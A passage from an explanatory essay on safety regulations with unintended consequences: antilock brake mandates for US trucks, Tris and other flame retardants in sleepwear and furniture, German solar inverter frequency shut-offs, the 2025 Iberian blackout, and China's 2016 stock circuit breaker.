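PACCAR, which builds Kenworth and Peterbilt trucks, and two trade associations sued in January 1975. The Ninth Circuit put the standard on hold while it considered the case, but U.S. Supreme Court Justice William Rehnquist lifted the hold in February 1976. He wrote in *Coleman v. PACCAR Inc* (1976) that the lower court had not considered whether the truck makers were likely to win, and that suspending the standard might cause irreparable harm. Makers therefore went on building trucks to the standard until the final ruling in April 1978.

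The judges found NHTSA's aims "both reasonable and practicable". PACCAR had argued that nobody had shown a need for better brakes. In response, the court cited studies of jackknifing and the common-sense danger of heavy trucks sharing the road with small cars that can stop much faster. It also accepted that antilock brakes, once perfected, would make the roads safer.

NHTSA lost the case because its evidence was weak. At the hearing in July 1976, its lawyers admitted that it had done no compliance testing in the 16 months since the standard took effect for trucks. Its only reliability testing before then was a 1971 University of Michigan study that left out stops at higher speeds. The agency otherwise relied on testimony from some manufacturers, tests of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975, and the lack of reported crashes caused by antilock brakes. The court thought this evidence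 was inadequate because the faults appeared in use and truck owners did not always report them.

The judges concluded from this that a regulator has a general duty to establish, "with all reasonable probability", that its rules do not make the roads more dangerous than they were before it intervened. NHTSA had strong evidence that trucks in service were not performing as the standard required, so it abused its legal discretion by failing to test more of them. The court struck down the 60 mph stopping distances and said that NHTSA could not enforce an antilock requirement until it had better data on the reliability and safety of trucks in use.

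On timing, the court drew on the Sixth Circuit's *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the early airbag case in which judges told NHTSA to specify its dummy more precisely. That decision had given the agency broad power to require technology that manufacturers had not yet perfected. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, carmakers would set the pace of safety improvements, as they had before the 1966 safety law. But if manufacturers showed, as a deadline approached, that a device needed more testing or development, the judges said the agency should decide again whether to extend the deadline, change the project or abandon it.

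In *Chrysler* this condition was almost an aside, because the court thought airbag development was going well. It cited a supplier, Eaton, that expected to solve the danger to a child standing near the dashboard "in the near future". The Ninth Circuit made the condition much firmer, saying that if the industry proves it needs more time to solve its start-up problems, the agency "must revise its timetables". NHTSA had already postponed the truck standard several times, and the judges said they understood its reluctance to do so again. The burden on the agency was still reasonable, because manufacturers first had to prove that they needed more time, not just ask for it.

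### What the court did not find

The judges wrote of a "strong probability" that a substantial number of the new trucks had created a "potentially more hazardous" situation. They gave no count of deaths or injuries caused by failed antilock units, and they did not find that the new trucks crashed more often than the old ones. By contrast, investigators confirmed individual deaths from first-generation airbags and Takata's inflators.

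Campbell and Carsten (1981), in *Fleet Accident Evaluation of FMVSS (Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard) 121*, compared crash rates per mile for trucks built before and after the standard. Their four-year study found no evidence of a substantial safety benefit, which is weaker than evidence of harm. Because so many antilock units were broken or disconnected, the result reflects how the rule worked in practice more than what a working antilock brake can do. They recommended that the government run small pilot programmes in future and plan its evaluation before a rule takes effect.

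NHTSA never accepted the court's view of the danger. Levin (1978) said so in *FMVSS Interpretation*, a letter from the agency to a trailer maker, and pointed out that much of Standard 121 remained in force, including its rules on how quickly brakes must respond. The letter also allowed dealers and repair shops to disconnect antilock units, even working ones, but if a unit had a safety defect, the manufacturer had to repair it.

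### How the requirement came back

The ruling nearly ended American production of antilock brakes. One manufacturer, AC Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. Development continued in Europe, where many countries required antilock brakes on new types of heavy truck from October 1991.

*Electronic Data Acquisition and Analysis for the NHTSA ABS Fleet Evaluation* (1990) records that NHTSA decided to test the devices thoroughly before considering another mandate. The agency put antilock brakes on 200 tractors and followed them for two years in ordinary service. Clarke, in *Reliability, maintainability and durability of heavy truck ABS systems*, says that 17 fleets in six cities took part. Nineteen antilock components failed, which NHTSA said was within the 4 to 20 failures it had predicted from European experience. The prediction was generous, because the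 European rate of one or two failures per 1,000 vehicles a month implies only five to ten. But 19 failures in 4,800 truck-months is about one per truck every 21 years, far better than in the 1970s.

The agency also ran track tests. With antilock brakes, every stop was stable, whether the truck was full or empty. The brakes shortened the stopping distance by as much as 47 percent in one test of a tractor without a trailer, but by only 4 percent with a full load.

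Congress ordered a new rulemaking on truck brakes in 1991, and NHTSA issued the rule in March 1995. New tractors had to have antilock brakes from March 1997, and new trailers and other air-braked trucks and buses had to have them a year later. The agency argued that the court's objections no longer applied because the technology was better, the fleet trial had shown that it was reliable, and the new rule did not require such aggressive brakes, so a failed unit would be less dangerous.

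The new rule also specified the device, which regulators had avoided doing in the old one. NHTSA explained that a pure performance standard would have needed an impractical number of tests, on dry, wet, icy and uneven surfaces at many speeds and loads. It therefore required a system that measures whether a wheel is slipping and adjusts the brake in response, and added one test for tractors, a 30 mph stop on a slippery curve. Some commenters called this an illegal design standard. The rule excluded non-electronic devices that could not sense slipping, but makers could choose among electronic ones. By 1995 regulators had good evidence that this technology worked, which made specifying it easier to justify.

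NHTSA also addressed the old problem of antilock systems failing without warning. Tractors needed one warning lamp in the cab for their own antilock system and another for the trailer's. For the first eight years, trailers also needed an outside lamp that the driver could see in the mirror, in case an older tractor was pulling them. The Federal Highway Administration, which regulated trucks in service, planned to require owners to keep the systems working.

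### What the second mandate achieved

Allen (2010), in *The Effectiveness of ABS in Heavy Truck Tractors and Trailers*, evaluated the new rule for NHTSA. Nobody knew how many miles each truck had driven, so he compared two kinds of crash. Antilock brakes might prevent a jackknife, but they can't help a truck that another vehicle hits from behind. If they work, crashes of the first kind should become rarer relative to the second:

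effectiveness = 1 − (relevant ÷ irrelevant crashes, with antilock) ÷ (relevant ÷ irrelevant crashes, without)

Across seven states, antilock brakes on the tractor reduced the relevant crashes by a statistically significant 6 percent, which amounted to 3 percent of all crashes that the police recorded. Before Allen adjusted for the age of the tractors, the estimated reduction in relevant crashes was 13 percent. The true effect may be somewhat larger than 6 percent, because some of the older tractors had antilock brakes and some of the newer ones had systems that no longer worked.

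Three percent is much less than officials had hoped. The economic assessment for the 1995 rule drew on a German study, in which NHTSA engineers judged that antilock brakes would have prevented almost 9 percent of the crashes of tractor-trailers and similar combinations. But such vehicles were in about 168,000 American crashes in 1992, so a 3 percent reduction would mean about 5,000 fewer crashes a year once every tractor had antilock brakes.

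Jackknifes fell the most, and in Florida they were 65 to 76 percent less common among tractors with antilock brakes. The estimated reduction in fatal crashes of all kinds was only 2 percent, too small to distinguish from chance. Fatal crashes in which the truck rear-ended another vehicle seemed to rise by 10 percent, but that wasn't statistically significant either.

A Texan named William Trescott cited these results in asking NHTSA to drop the requirement, or at least to let drivers switch the system off. He suggested that antilock brakes kept bad drivers employed by preventing the jackknifes that would have got them fired. NHTSA refused in 2011, saying that neither it nor Trescott had any data to support the idea. It admitted that it could not explain the rise in fatal rear-end crashes, but thought that one uncertain result for one type of crash did not justify giving up a device that reduced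 crashes overall.

By then the agency was again asking for stronger brakes. From August 2011, most new tractors had to stop in 30 percent less distance, and the limit for a tractor without a trailer fell from 335 feet to 235. NHTSA expected the improved brakes to save 227 lives a year once every tractor had them. It could set the shorter limit safely because working antilock brakes let a driver press the pedal fully without locking the wheels. The antilock brakes on too many trucks built in 1975 could not be relied on to prevent locking.

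## Flame retardants in children's sleepwear and furniture

In the mid-1970s, American manufacturers treated many children's pajamas with a flame retardant known as Tris to pass a federal flammability test. Unlike the antilock brakes of 1975, which often failed, Tris worked as intended, but it also damaged DNA and came off the fabric. The government banned it from children's clothing in 1977. California adopted a similar test for furniture foam in 1975 and kept it until 2013.

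### The sleepwear test

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Americans heard of children who were severely burned when their nightclothes caught fire, including a four-year-old in Minnesota whose pajama top ignited. The Department of Commerce set a strict standard for children's sleepwear based on about 100 such reports, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1999), a study by GAO, Congress's auditors. The standard took effect in 1972 for sizes up to 6X, and a nearly identical one for sizes 7 to 14 followed in 1975.

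In the test, a laboratory held a gas flame to the bottom edge of the fabric for three seconds. The charred area could be no more than seven inches long, even after 50 washes. This performance standard named no fabric or chemical, but untreated cotton couldn't pass and treated cotton was too expensive to compete. Cotton's share of children's sleepwear fell from 56 percent in 1971 to 13 percent in 1975, and synthetics made up the rest (Blum and Ames, 1977, *Flame-Retardant Additives as Possible Cancer Hazards*).

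Small details of the test had a large effect on which fabrics passed. The laboratory first dried the fabric in an oven to represent very dry homes. This removed the moisture that wool and cotton normally hold, and even wool, which is naturally fire-resistant, failed. Polyester also resists fire fairly well, because it melts and drips away from a flame. But the standard for the smaller sizes had a provision about those drips that polyester could meet only with an additive. Blum and Ames cited evidence that the drips weren't much of a burn hazard.

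The cheapest additive was tris(2,3-dibromopropyl) phosphate, or Tris. Chemists think its bromine slows burning by capturing the highly reactive fragments of molecules that keep the fire going in the hot gas around a fabric. About half of children's sleepwear contained Tris, at up to 10 percent of the fabric's weight. Around two thirds of American production of Tris went into children's clothing, according to *Update of the risk assessment on emerging and novel brominated flame retardants*, a European food-safety review.

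### The evidence against Tris

Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames, biochemists at Berkeley, tested Tris on bacteria that Ames had bred to need histidine, a nutrient most bacteria make. In this test, researchers put about a billion of the bacteria on a dish with the chemical and count the colonies that grow without enough histidine, each of which comes from a bacterium whose DNA has mutated. Adding ground-up liver shows whether the body's enzymes would turn the chemical into something more dangerous. About 90 percent of the known carcinogens researchers had tried in the test caused mutations, and Tris caused more mutations than several chemicals known to cause cancer in people did.

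Animal tests also suggested that children absorbed Tris through their skin. Tris applied to rabbits' skin raised the bromine level in their blood, and a rat wearing a Tris-treated gauze pad excreted a breakdown product of the chemical. A pair of pajamas could easily carry six grams of loose Tris on its surface. Three washes would have removed much of this without weakening the fire protection, but manufacturers didn't wash the garments before sale, reportedly because of the cost and because customers liked new-looking clothes.

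Blum and Ames tried to weigh the cancer risk from Tris against the burns prevented. By a newer estimate, flammable fabrics killed about 500 Americans a year, rather than the 4,000 in a federal estimate that supporters of stricter rules often cited. Children's nightwear might account for a fifth of the 500. On that basis, the sleepwear standard might prevent 100 deaths and 3,000 burns a year among 50 million children. If Tris eventually gave cancer to one in 1,000 of those children, it would cause 50,000 cases. An experiment on a few hundred animals could easily miss a risk of one in 1,000.

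They acknowledged that their figures for burns were rough, and nobody had measured the cancer risk to people. But the comparison explains why they thought an untested chemical should not be used in pajamas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which had taken over the standard in 1973, said it had no authority to make companies test flame retardants for cancer before using them. Chemical companies typically ran only short-term toxicity tests, so a manufacturer could meet every legal requirement without anyone checking whether the chemical caused cancer.

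### The ban and the unsold pajamas

The National Cancer Institute soon found that Tris in food caused cancer in rats and mice. In April 1977 the CPSC banned the sale of children's clothing that contained it (CPSC, 1977). About 18 million treated sleepwear garments were on sale, and as many as 120 million more were in homes. Manufacturers had to buy back the unsold garments, and parents could return any they hadn't washed. The ban exempted washed garments on the grounds that three washes removed much of the chemical.

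That exemption looked worse the following year, when *Children absorb tris-BP flame retardant from sleepwear* (Blum, Gold and colleagues, 1978) reported a breakdown product of Tris in the urine of ten children, eight of whom were wearing well-washed sleepwear. The breakdown product was itself a mutagen. Ten children are enough to show that children absorbed the chemical, but not how many it harmed. CPSC knew of no human cancer caused by Tris when it announced the ban. Investigators could tell from a child's injuries that an airbag had killed them, but a cancer caused by Tris would appear decades later and look like any other cancer.

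Getting rid of the stock took years. Some shops kept selling it, and in August 1977 a judge permanently barred Federated Department Stores from doing so (CPSC, 1977). Manufacturers also exported about 2.4 million garments before May 1978, when the agency reversed its view that the law allowed this. Its chairman, Susan King, gave the 2.4 million figure at a hearing of the House Committee on Government Operations (1978).

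CPSC then ordered companies to report what they still had, and 76 of them declared about nine million garments. By 1981 they had destroyed 3.9 million, many of them cut up for industrial rags. Almost five million were still in storage, and some had turned up in shops again. The agency said in a letter that companies were reluctant to destroy garments they might be compensated for under a bill Congress was considering. The letter is in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *TRIS (Chemical Flame Retardant)*, a folder of government correspondence.

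President Carter had refused to sign an earlier version of the bill in November 1978. In a memorandum printed in the Congressional Record (1978), he argued that the government might have to pay whenever new information showed that a product used to meet a standard was dangerous. He also thought companies were responsible for the safety of what they sold. Supporters of the bill replied that the government had first demanded flame resistance and then banned the means of achieving it. Carroll Campbell, a congressman from South Carolina, wrote that the textile industry had warned in 1971 about unknown toxic effects.

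The standard had never required Tris, so Carter's position was defensible when applied to the companies that chose the chemical. It was harder on the firms that sewed the pajamas, which often knew only that their fabric had passed the flammability test. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 97-395* (1982) eventually let companies claim their losses in court.

### How the sleepwear standard survived

CPSC banned the chemical but kept the flammability test. Some pajamas on sale in late 1977 contained a close relative, chlorinated Tris, which manufacturers dropped after it also proved to be a mutagen. The agency later removed the provision about drips, and most sleepwear makers settled on polyester without added retardants.

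In the 1980s many parents wanted cotton again but couldn't buy it as ordinary sleepwear, so they put their children to bed in long underwear or big T-shirts. Loose cotton T-shirts catch fire easily. In 1996 the CPSC exempted tight-fitting sleepwear and clothes for babies up to nine months old. Tight clothes are less likely to touch a flame, and they burn slowly because little air gets underneath.

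The agency refused to drop the rest of the standard. CPSC's *Standard for the Flammability of Children's Sleepwear* (1996) reports that hospitals treated only about 90 children a year for sleepwear burns between 1980 and 1994, which the agency took as a sign that the rule worked. Ann Brown, who chaired the agency, voted against even the limited exemptions for that reason. Thomas Moore voted for them but pointed out that fewer adults now smoked and that cigarette lighters had become child-resistant. He would have preferred the exemptions to lapse after a trial period if burns had increased, but he could find no legal way to do this, according to the statements CPSC published with the vote. Lawmakers could write similar expiry clauses into new mandates.

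The standard very probably prevented serious burns. In 1977 CPSC reported that children in flame-resistant sleepwear had much less severe injuries than other burned children. No one knows how many burns the standard prevented, because the earlier figure of 3,000 burns a year was a guess and the later figure of 90 covers only emergency rooms.

It was also unclear whether the 1996 change did harm. GAO found that the roughly 100 emergency rooms in CPSC's national sample had recorded 13 sleepwear burns in nine years, too few to show a trend. The Shriners Hospitals, which specialise in burns, treated 14 children for sleepwear-related burns in 1995–1996 and 36 in 1998–1999, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute. The National Cotton Council denied that the new rule was responsible. The increase deserves attention, but the hospitals' totals don't show what the children were wearing.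 CPSC investigated 40 burns involving clothes worn to bed, and 28 of them involved oversized or loose T-shirts, which neither version of the sleepwear standard covered.

### California's test for furniture foam

California's Technical Bulletin 117 (TB 117) required the foam in upholstered furniture to withstand a small flame, about the size of a candle's, for 12 seconds. It applied only to furniture sold in California, but many manufacturers made all their furniture to the Californian standard because that was easier than running two production lines. The rule therefore put flame retardants into homes across the country, and North American furniture came to contain far more of them than European furniture did.

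For many years the usual flame retardant was pentaBDE, one of the bromine compounds called PBDEs. *Why is it So Difficult to Choose Safer Alternatives for Hazardous Chemicals?* says that the Americas accounted for the vast majority of the world's pentaBDE use. According to Boston University, a later study found flame retardants in 85 percent of the American couches tested, and in 94 percent of those bought after 2005.

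A basic weakness of TB 117 was that its test held a candle flame to bare foam for 12 seconds. On a real sofa, a flame reaches the cover fabric first. The burning fabric then exposes the foam to a much larger and longer-lasting fire, and the modest amount of retardant needed to pass the test does little against it. A manufacturer could put certified foam under a fabric that burned fiercely.

Furniture and bedding fires started by cigarettes and other smoking materials caused 27 percent of American fire deaths in the 1970s, compared with 5 percent for those started by open flames. Blum and Ames gave these figures before most of the retardant went into sofas. They suggested making cigarettes that go out by themselves when nobody is smoking them. They had found a few brands that went out in under five minutes, while most burned for 15 to 22. The House of Representatives had just voted down a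 proposal to let the CPSC regulate how cigarettes burn.

### Replacing one retardant with another

By 2003 researchers knew that PBDEs lasted a long time in the environment and built up in living things. California banned pentaBDE, but the foam still had to pass the same test, so manufacturers switched to other chemicals, including chlorinated Tris, which clothing makers had given up in the 1970s. A Duke University team later found that Americans' exposure to chlorinated Tris had risen sharply in about a decade, according to *Flame Retardant Roulette* by the campaign group EWG.

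PentaBDE had also been a substitute. An earlier family of retardants, the PBBs, fell out of use after workers in Michigan accidentally mixed less than half a tonne into cattle feed. Farmers there had to destroy about 30,000 cattle and 1.5 million chickens. PBDEs, which have a similar structure, replaced them. Each ban dealt with one chemical and left in place the test that created the demand.

The evidence of exposure is strong. Americans had up to ten times as much PBDE in their bodies as Europeans, and the chemicals leave slowly, with a half-life of 1 to 12 years, according to *Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Thyroid Cancer*. There is also good evidence that various PBDEs disrupt hormones and harm reproduction and the developing brain in animals. Chlorinated Tris causes liver, kidney and testicular tumours in laboratory animals.

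Evidence about people is more mixed. The most worrying comes from studies that follow mothers and their children, which have linked higher PBDE exposure before birth to slightly lower IQ. These studies measured exposure in individuals, but they can't rule out every other difference between families. The links to diabetes are weaker. An effect on the thyroid is plausible because some retardants resemble thyroid hormones, but that doesn't show that ordinary exposure causes disease. *Brominated and Chlorinated Flame Retardants* (Birnbaum and Bergman, 2010) introduced a statement of concern about the whole group of brominated and chlorinated retardants, which nearly 150 scientists from 22 countries signed. The statement shows how widely experts shared the worry, but it wasn't new evidence. Nobody has a credible count of the people furniture retardants have made ill.

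### Why the test lasted until 2013

NHTSA relaxed its crash test six years after the first confirmed airbag death, but California kept TB 117 for 38 years, including a decade after the problems with PBDEs became clear. Nobody could identify a particular person poisoned by a sofa, and few politicians wanted to risk repealing a fire-safety rule shortly before a fatal fire.

The companies that made the retardants used the fear of fire. In 2012 the Chicago Tribune investigated Citizens for Fire Safety, a group that fought changes to California's flammability rule for furniture and presented itself as a coalition of firefighters, doctors and community leaders. Its only members were the three largest manufacturers of flame retardants. A prominent burn surgeon testified for the group, telling Californian legislators that a baby had died in a fire on a pillow without retardants. The newspaper found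 no record of such a baby. It also reported that cigarette companies had encouraged the use of flame-retardant furniture, which drew attention away from the cigarettes that started the fires.

The manufacturers also had an argument that didn't depend on invented patients. In a government experiment published in 1988, rooms furnished with flame-retardant products gave people about 15 times as long to escape as rooms with untreated ones. But the experiment used much more retardant than ordinary household furniture contained, and its lead author, Vytenis Babrauskas, objected to the industry's use of it to defend TB 117. The experiment is good evidence that heavily treated furniture can slow a fire, but not that TB 117 did.

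After the Tribune's articles, Governor Jerry Brown ordered a new standard. Chemtura, one of the three manufacturers, sued to stop it in 2014 and lost.

### The smoulder test

The new standard, TB 117-2013, took effect in January 2014 and dropped the open-flame test. In the fabric test, a technician builds a small model of the corner where a seat meets its back, using the cover fabric over standard foam, and lays a lit cigarette in the crevice. The fabric fails if the model is still smouldering after 45 minutes, bursts into flame, or chars more than 1.8 inches up the back. Other tests cover the filling and any barrier layer between the fabric and filling. Many ordinary fabrics pass, so manufacturers no longer need retardants in the foam, as *Identifying Chemical Groups for Biomonitoring* notes.

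Congress made TB 117-2013 the national standard in December 2020, and it took effect in June 2021. Some fire-safety specialists still wanted an open-flame test, since a sofa that resists a cigarette can burn quickly if a child holds a lighter to it. They are right that the new test doesn't cover this danger, but the old one covered it poorly. A better open-flame test would have to use the fabric and foam together, and furniture would have to be able to pass it without the same chemicals.

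TB 117-2013 makes retardants unnecessary but doesn't prohibit them. California separately banned most of them from new furniture starting in 2020. CPSC had voted in 2017 to begin work on national limits on retardants in furniture, mattresses, children's products and electronics casings, after a petition from consumer and environmental groups. Safer Chemicals, Healthy Families welcomed that decision in *CPSC votes to protect consumers from toxic flame retardants*.

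Early measurements of household dust are encouraging. A team led by Kathryn Rodgers found in 2021 that levels of several retardants fell in Californian homes after people replaced an old sofa or its foam. Falling levels of PBDEs in the wider population are weaker evidence of the new test's effect, because manufacturers had stopped using pentaBDE years before it. The test's effect on fires is even harder to measure, because people keep sofas for decades, so treated and untreated ones will be in use together for a long time. By 2011 every state also required cigarettes designed to go out when left alone, much as Blum and Ames had suggested in 1977, and these should have reduced furniture fires whatever was in the foam.

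## Automatic shut-offs in German solar power and Chinese stock trading

Unlike an airbag, which can kill someone on its own, some safety devices are dangerous only in large numbers. Germany required small solar systems to disconnect from the grid when its frequency reached 50.2 hertz. By 2011 there were so many of these systems that they could have caused a blackout by all switching off together, but engineers found the danger before that happened. In China, an automatic trading halt did cause disruption, closing the stock markets early on two days in the first trading week of 2016.

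### Why solar systems switched off at 50.2 hertz

Europe's grid carries alternating current at 50 hertz, or 50 cycles a second. The large generators in power stations turn in step with it. They speed up when they feed in more electricity than customers are using, which raises the frequency, and slow down when they feed in too little, which lowers it. Grid operators keep a reserve of power that they can add or withdraw to bring the frequency back to 50 hertz.

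Requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006 obliged any generator on the low-voltage network, which serves homes and small businesses, to switch off immediately if the grid frequency reached 50.2 hertz. Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys notes that solar power played a negligible role in Germany at the time. The rule made sense, because a frequency that high means the grid has too much power. Even *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, a critical case study by the engineering company DNV, calls the rule appropriate in itself.

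The effect of the shut-off rule depended on how many solar systems followed it. The grid loses only 3 megawatts if 300 systems of 10 kilowatts each switch off, which hardly matters, but 300,000 would take away 3 gigawatts, the largest sudden loss that the European grid can absorb. Generous subsidies led Germany to install far more than that. *Grid-related ancillary services*, a page from the German economics ministry (BMWi), says that about 9 gigawatts of solar capacity could have shut down at once, equivalent to 9 to 13 large power stations.

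Suppose a surplus of 2 gigawatts pushes the frequency to 50.2 hertz on a sunny day. The solar systems switch off and remove 9 gigawatts, which turns the surplus into a shortage of 7. The frequency then plunges to 49.5 hertz, where wind farms, biomass plants and other small generators, with a total capacity of 27 gigawatts, were also set to disconnect. A moderate surplus could therefore have ended in a blackout. If the frequency did recover, the solar systems might all reconnect at once, push it back above 50.2 hertz and switch off again, which DNV calls the "yo-yo effect".

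The German engineering association VDE said the grid frequency had never reached 50.2 hertz in normal operation and probably wouldn't. But it had reached that level in Germany during two major disturbances, the Italian blackout of 2003 and a European grid failure in 2006. Both happened at night, when solar panels produce no power. Döring calculated that by 2012 a similar disturbance on a sunny day could have disconnected up to 14 gigawatts of solar power, more than four times the loss the grid could absorb.

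### How engineers found the problem

An inverter, the device that converts a solar panel's current for the grid, passed its test by switching off at exactly 50.2 hertz, so testing inverters one at a time could not reveal the danger of many switching off at once. DNV recommends connecting real equipment to a computer simulation of the whole grid, which it says would have exposed the problem. Multiplying the number of systems by their output would also have given a rough estimate of how much power the grid could lose.

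Grid operators and the solar industry began working together on a solution in 2010 and commissioned a study from Ecofys and the University of Stuttgart. *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), a summary of the results, recommended modifying about 315,000 systems larger than 10 kilowatts, totaling some 9 gigawatts. The recommendation excluded small rooftop systems on family homes. An installer would have to visit most sites, because remote maintenance was often possible only for systems far larger than 100 kilowatts. The summary estimated the cost at €65 million to €175 million, or roughly €200 to €550 per system.

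The owners had done nothing wrong. VDE's *Nachrüstung von Solarstromanlagen zur Lösung der 50,2-Hz-Problematik geplant* (2011), a press release announcing the retrofit plan, says that installers had always set the inverters according to the rules then in force. The rule was dangerous because everyone followed it. If a few installers had been careless, the inverters would have switched off less abruptly as a group.

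### The gradual replacement

A new technical standard, VDE-AR-N 4105, became compulsory for new systems in January 2012. Above 50.2 hertz, an inverter now reduces its output gradually, and it disconnects only at 51.5. The electricians' magazine de (2011) explains the calculation. The inverter records its output at the moment when the frequency passes 50.2 hertz, and reduces it by 40 percent of that amount for each additional hertz:

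P = P_M × (1 − 0.4 × (f − 50.2))

P is the permitted output, P_M is the recorded output and f is the frequency in hertz. Take a system that is producing 15 kilowatts as the frequency passes 50.2. At 50.7 hertz, it may produce

15 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 12 kilowatts

The table compares this system's output under the two rules.

| Grid frequency | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50.1 Hz | 15 kW | 15 kW |
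| 50.3 Hz | 0 | 14.4 kW |
| 50.7 Hz | 0 | 12 kW |
| 51.2 Hz | 0 | 9 kW |
| Just below 51.5 Hz | 0 | about 7.2 kW |
| 51.5 Hz and above | 0 | 0 |

If the frequency rises to 50.3 hertz, the output of 9 gigawatts of solar power now falls by 0.36 gigawatts instead of shutting off entirely. Once the frequency is back below 50.2 hertz, an inverter may raise its output by only 10 percent of its maximum per minute, which prevents the yo-yo effect.

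Many older inverters could only be on or off. For these, the government's ordinance, *Verordnung zur Gewährleistung der technischen Sicherheit und Systemstabilität des Elektrizitätsversorgungsnetzes* (Bundesministerium der Justiz, 2012), listed 16 cut-off frequencies between 50.25 and 51 hertz and required solar capacity to be spread evenly across them. If all 9 gigawatts had been divided equally, each step would have removed about 0.56 gigawatts. Each inverter would still switch off completely, but the fleet would respond almost as smoothly as one with modern inverters.

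### The retrofit

The ordinance gave network operators until the end of 2014 to modify the existing systems. Döring now put their number at about 400,000 and reported that installers could handle at most 11,000 a month. Even at full speed from August 2012, installers would have finished only about 319,000 by the deadline. The work did fall behind, and pv magazine reported in 2014 that about half of the systems were ready.

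This was still an easy repair compared with the Takata recalls. Most inverters needed only new software or a changed setting, and the ordinance exempted systems that could be fixed only by replacing the inverter. Network operators knew where the systems were, and owners didn't pay for the standard work. Owners who refused to cooperate could lose their subsidised electricity price. The government also had to order changes at about 21,000 wind, biomass and other plants because of the 49.5 hertz threshold.

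Gradual reduction of output has been compulsory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that this method has helped stabilise the grid's frequency in real disturbances.

### Protective disconnections in the 2025 Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, a blackout across mainland Spain and Portugal left more than 50 million people without electricity, some for as long as 16 hours. Generators disconnecting to avoid damage played a large part, but they reacted to high voltage instead of high frequency.

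Grid operators control voltage mainly through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the network and equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage nearby. Many Spanish solar and wind plants were absorbing reactive power that day, so when high voltage made one disconnect, the voltage rose further and others disconnected too. Bialek (2026) calls this a vicious circle in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*.

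The grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the association of European grid operators on the official investigation, 355 megawatts disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 megawatts disconnected in Badajoz 19 seconds later, followed almost at once by 928 megawatts across five provinces. Automatic schemes then cut off customers to save the rest of the grid. The schemes worked as designed, but they were designed mainly for power shortages and couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

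Some plants had disconnected too readily. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some had voltage thresholds below the level the rules required, and that others tripped without the short delay that would have let a brief spike pass. The plants were at fault for those settings, but Spain's rules also left little margin. They allowed the main transmission lines to run at up to 435 kilovolts in some conditions, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age.

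The investigators treated the disconnections as one of several causes. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the UK Energy Research Centre, quotes their conclusion that the key problem was ineffective voltage control. Spain required most solar and wind plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. The grid operator had already proposed changing this rule and was waiting for regulatory approval. Some conventional power stations also did less to control voltage than they should have. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) notes that the cause of some early disconnections is still unknown because the owners had no recordings of the fault.

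Data from two inverter makers showed rooftop systems tripping as the voltage rose. As in Germany, each system was too small to affect the grid on its own, and grid operators could neither monitor nor control most of them. The investigation recommended checking protection settings and updating the requirements for small solar systems so that they stay connected through short periods of high voltage.

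### China's four-day circuit breaker

A stock market circuit breaker stops trading after a large price movement. It is supposed to give investors time to think and buyers time to appear. China introduced one for its whole market at the start of 2016, after a turbulent August in 2015. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies, rose or fell by 5 percent, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7 percent, it stopped for the rest of the day.

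On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped. When trading resumed, the index reached the 7 percent limit in seven minutes, according to Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016). Trading volume rose to its highest level of the day as investors tried to sell before the market closed. The China Securities Regulatory Commission defended the breaker the next day, saying the market needed time to adapt, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge*.

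The breaker closed the market again on 7 January, after 14 minutes of trading and a 15-minute halt, in the shortest trading day ever recorded in China, according to the World Economic Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016). The commission suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman said the breaker was "not the main reason" for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

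Investors did have other reasons to sell. A temporary ban on sales by shareholders who owned more than 5 percent of a company was about to expire, and some analysts expected them to sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) describes a trader who, that Monday morning, knew about both the expiring ban and the new breaker, either of which was a good reason to sell before everyone else did.

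### The magnet effect

Someone who may need to sell shares today can usually wait to see whether the price recovers. When a halt is near, waiting is risky because trading may stop before they can sell. So people sell early, which pushes the price down and brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to attract the price.

The magnet effect is the amount by which the breaker itself raises the probability that the market will fall to the threshold. Even without a breaker, a market that has fallen 6 percent is more likely to reach 7 percent than one that has fallen 1 percent, so that difference alone is not evidence of a magnet effect.

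*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen even if nobody panics. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how much shares are worth. The optimists borrow money to buy more shares, and while the market is open they can limit their risk by selling some if prices fall. Once trading stops, they can't sell, and a further fall in value could leave them unable to repay their loans. They therefore have to sell the shares they bought with borrowed money before the halt, and the only buyers are the pessimists, who will pay only what they think the shares are worth.

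Suppose optimists value a share at 100 yuan and pessimists at 90, and the price is 98 because the optimists have most of the money. As a halt approaches, the price has to move toward 90, and most of that 8-yuan fall has nothing to do with news about the company. Investors also expect this fall, so the price starts to drop before the halt is certain, and each piece of bad news moves it more than usual.

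In the model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold, trading surges, and large falls become more likely than large rises. In an earlier version, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) found that merely having a breaker makes prices more likely to reach the level that triggers it.

### Evidence for and against

Trading on 4 January looks very much like the model, with heavy selling and a rapid fall to the second threshold. Chen and colleagues' own analysis of market data also supports their predictions. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied both days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* and concluded that the breaker failed to calm the market, added to volatility and made prices slower to reflect what investors knew.

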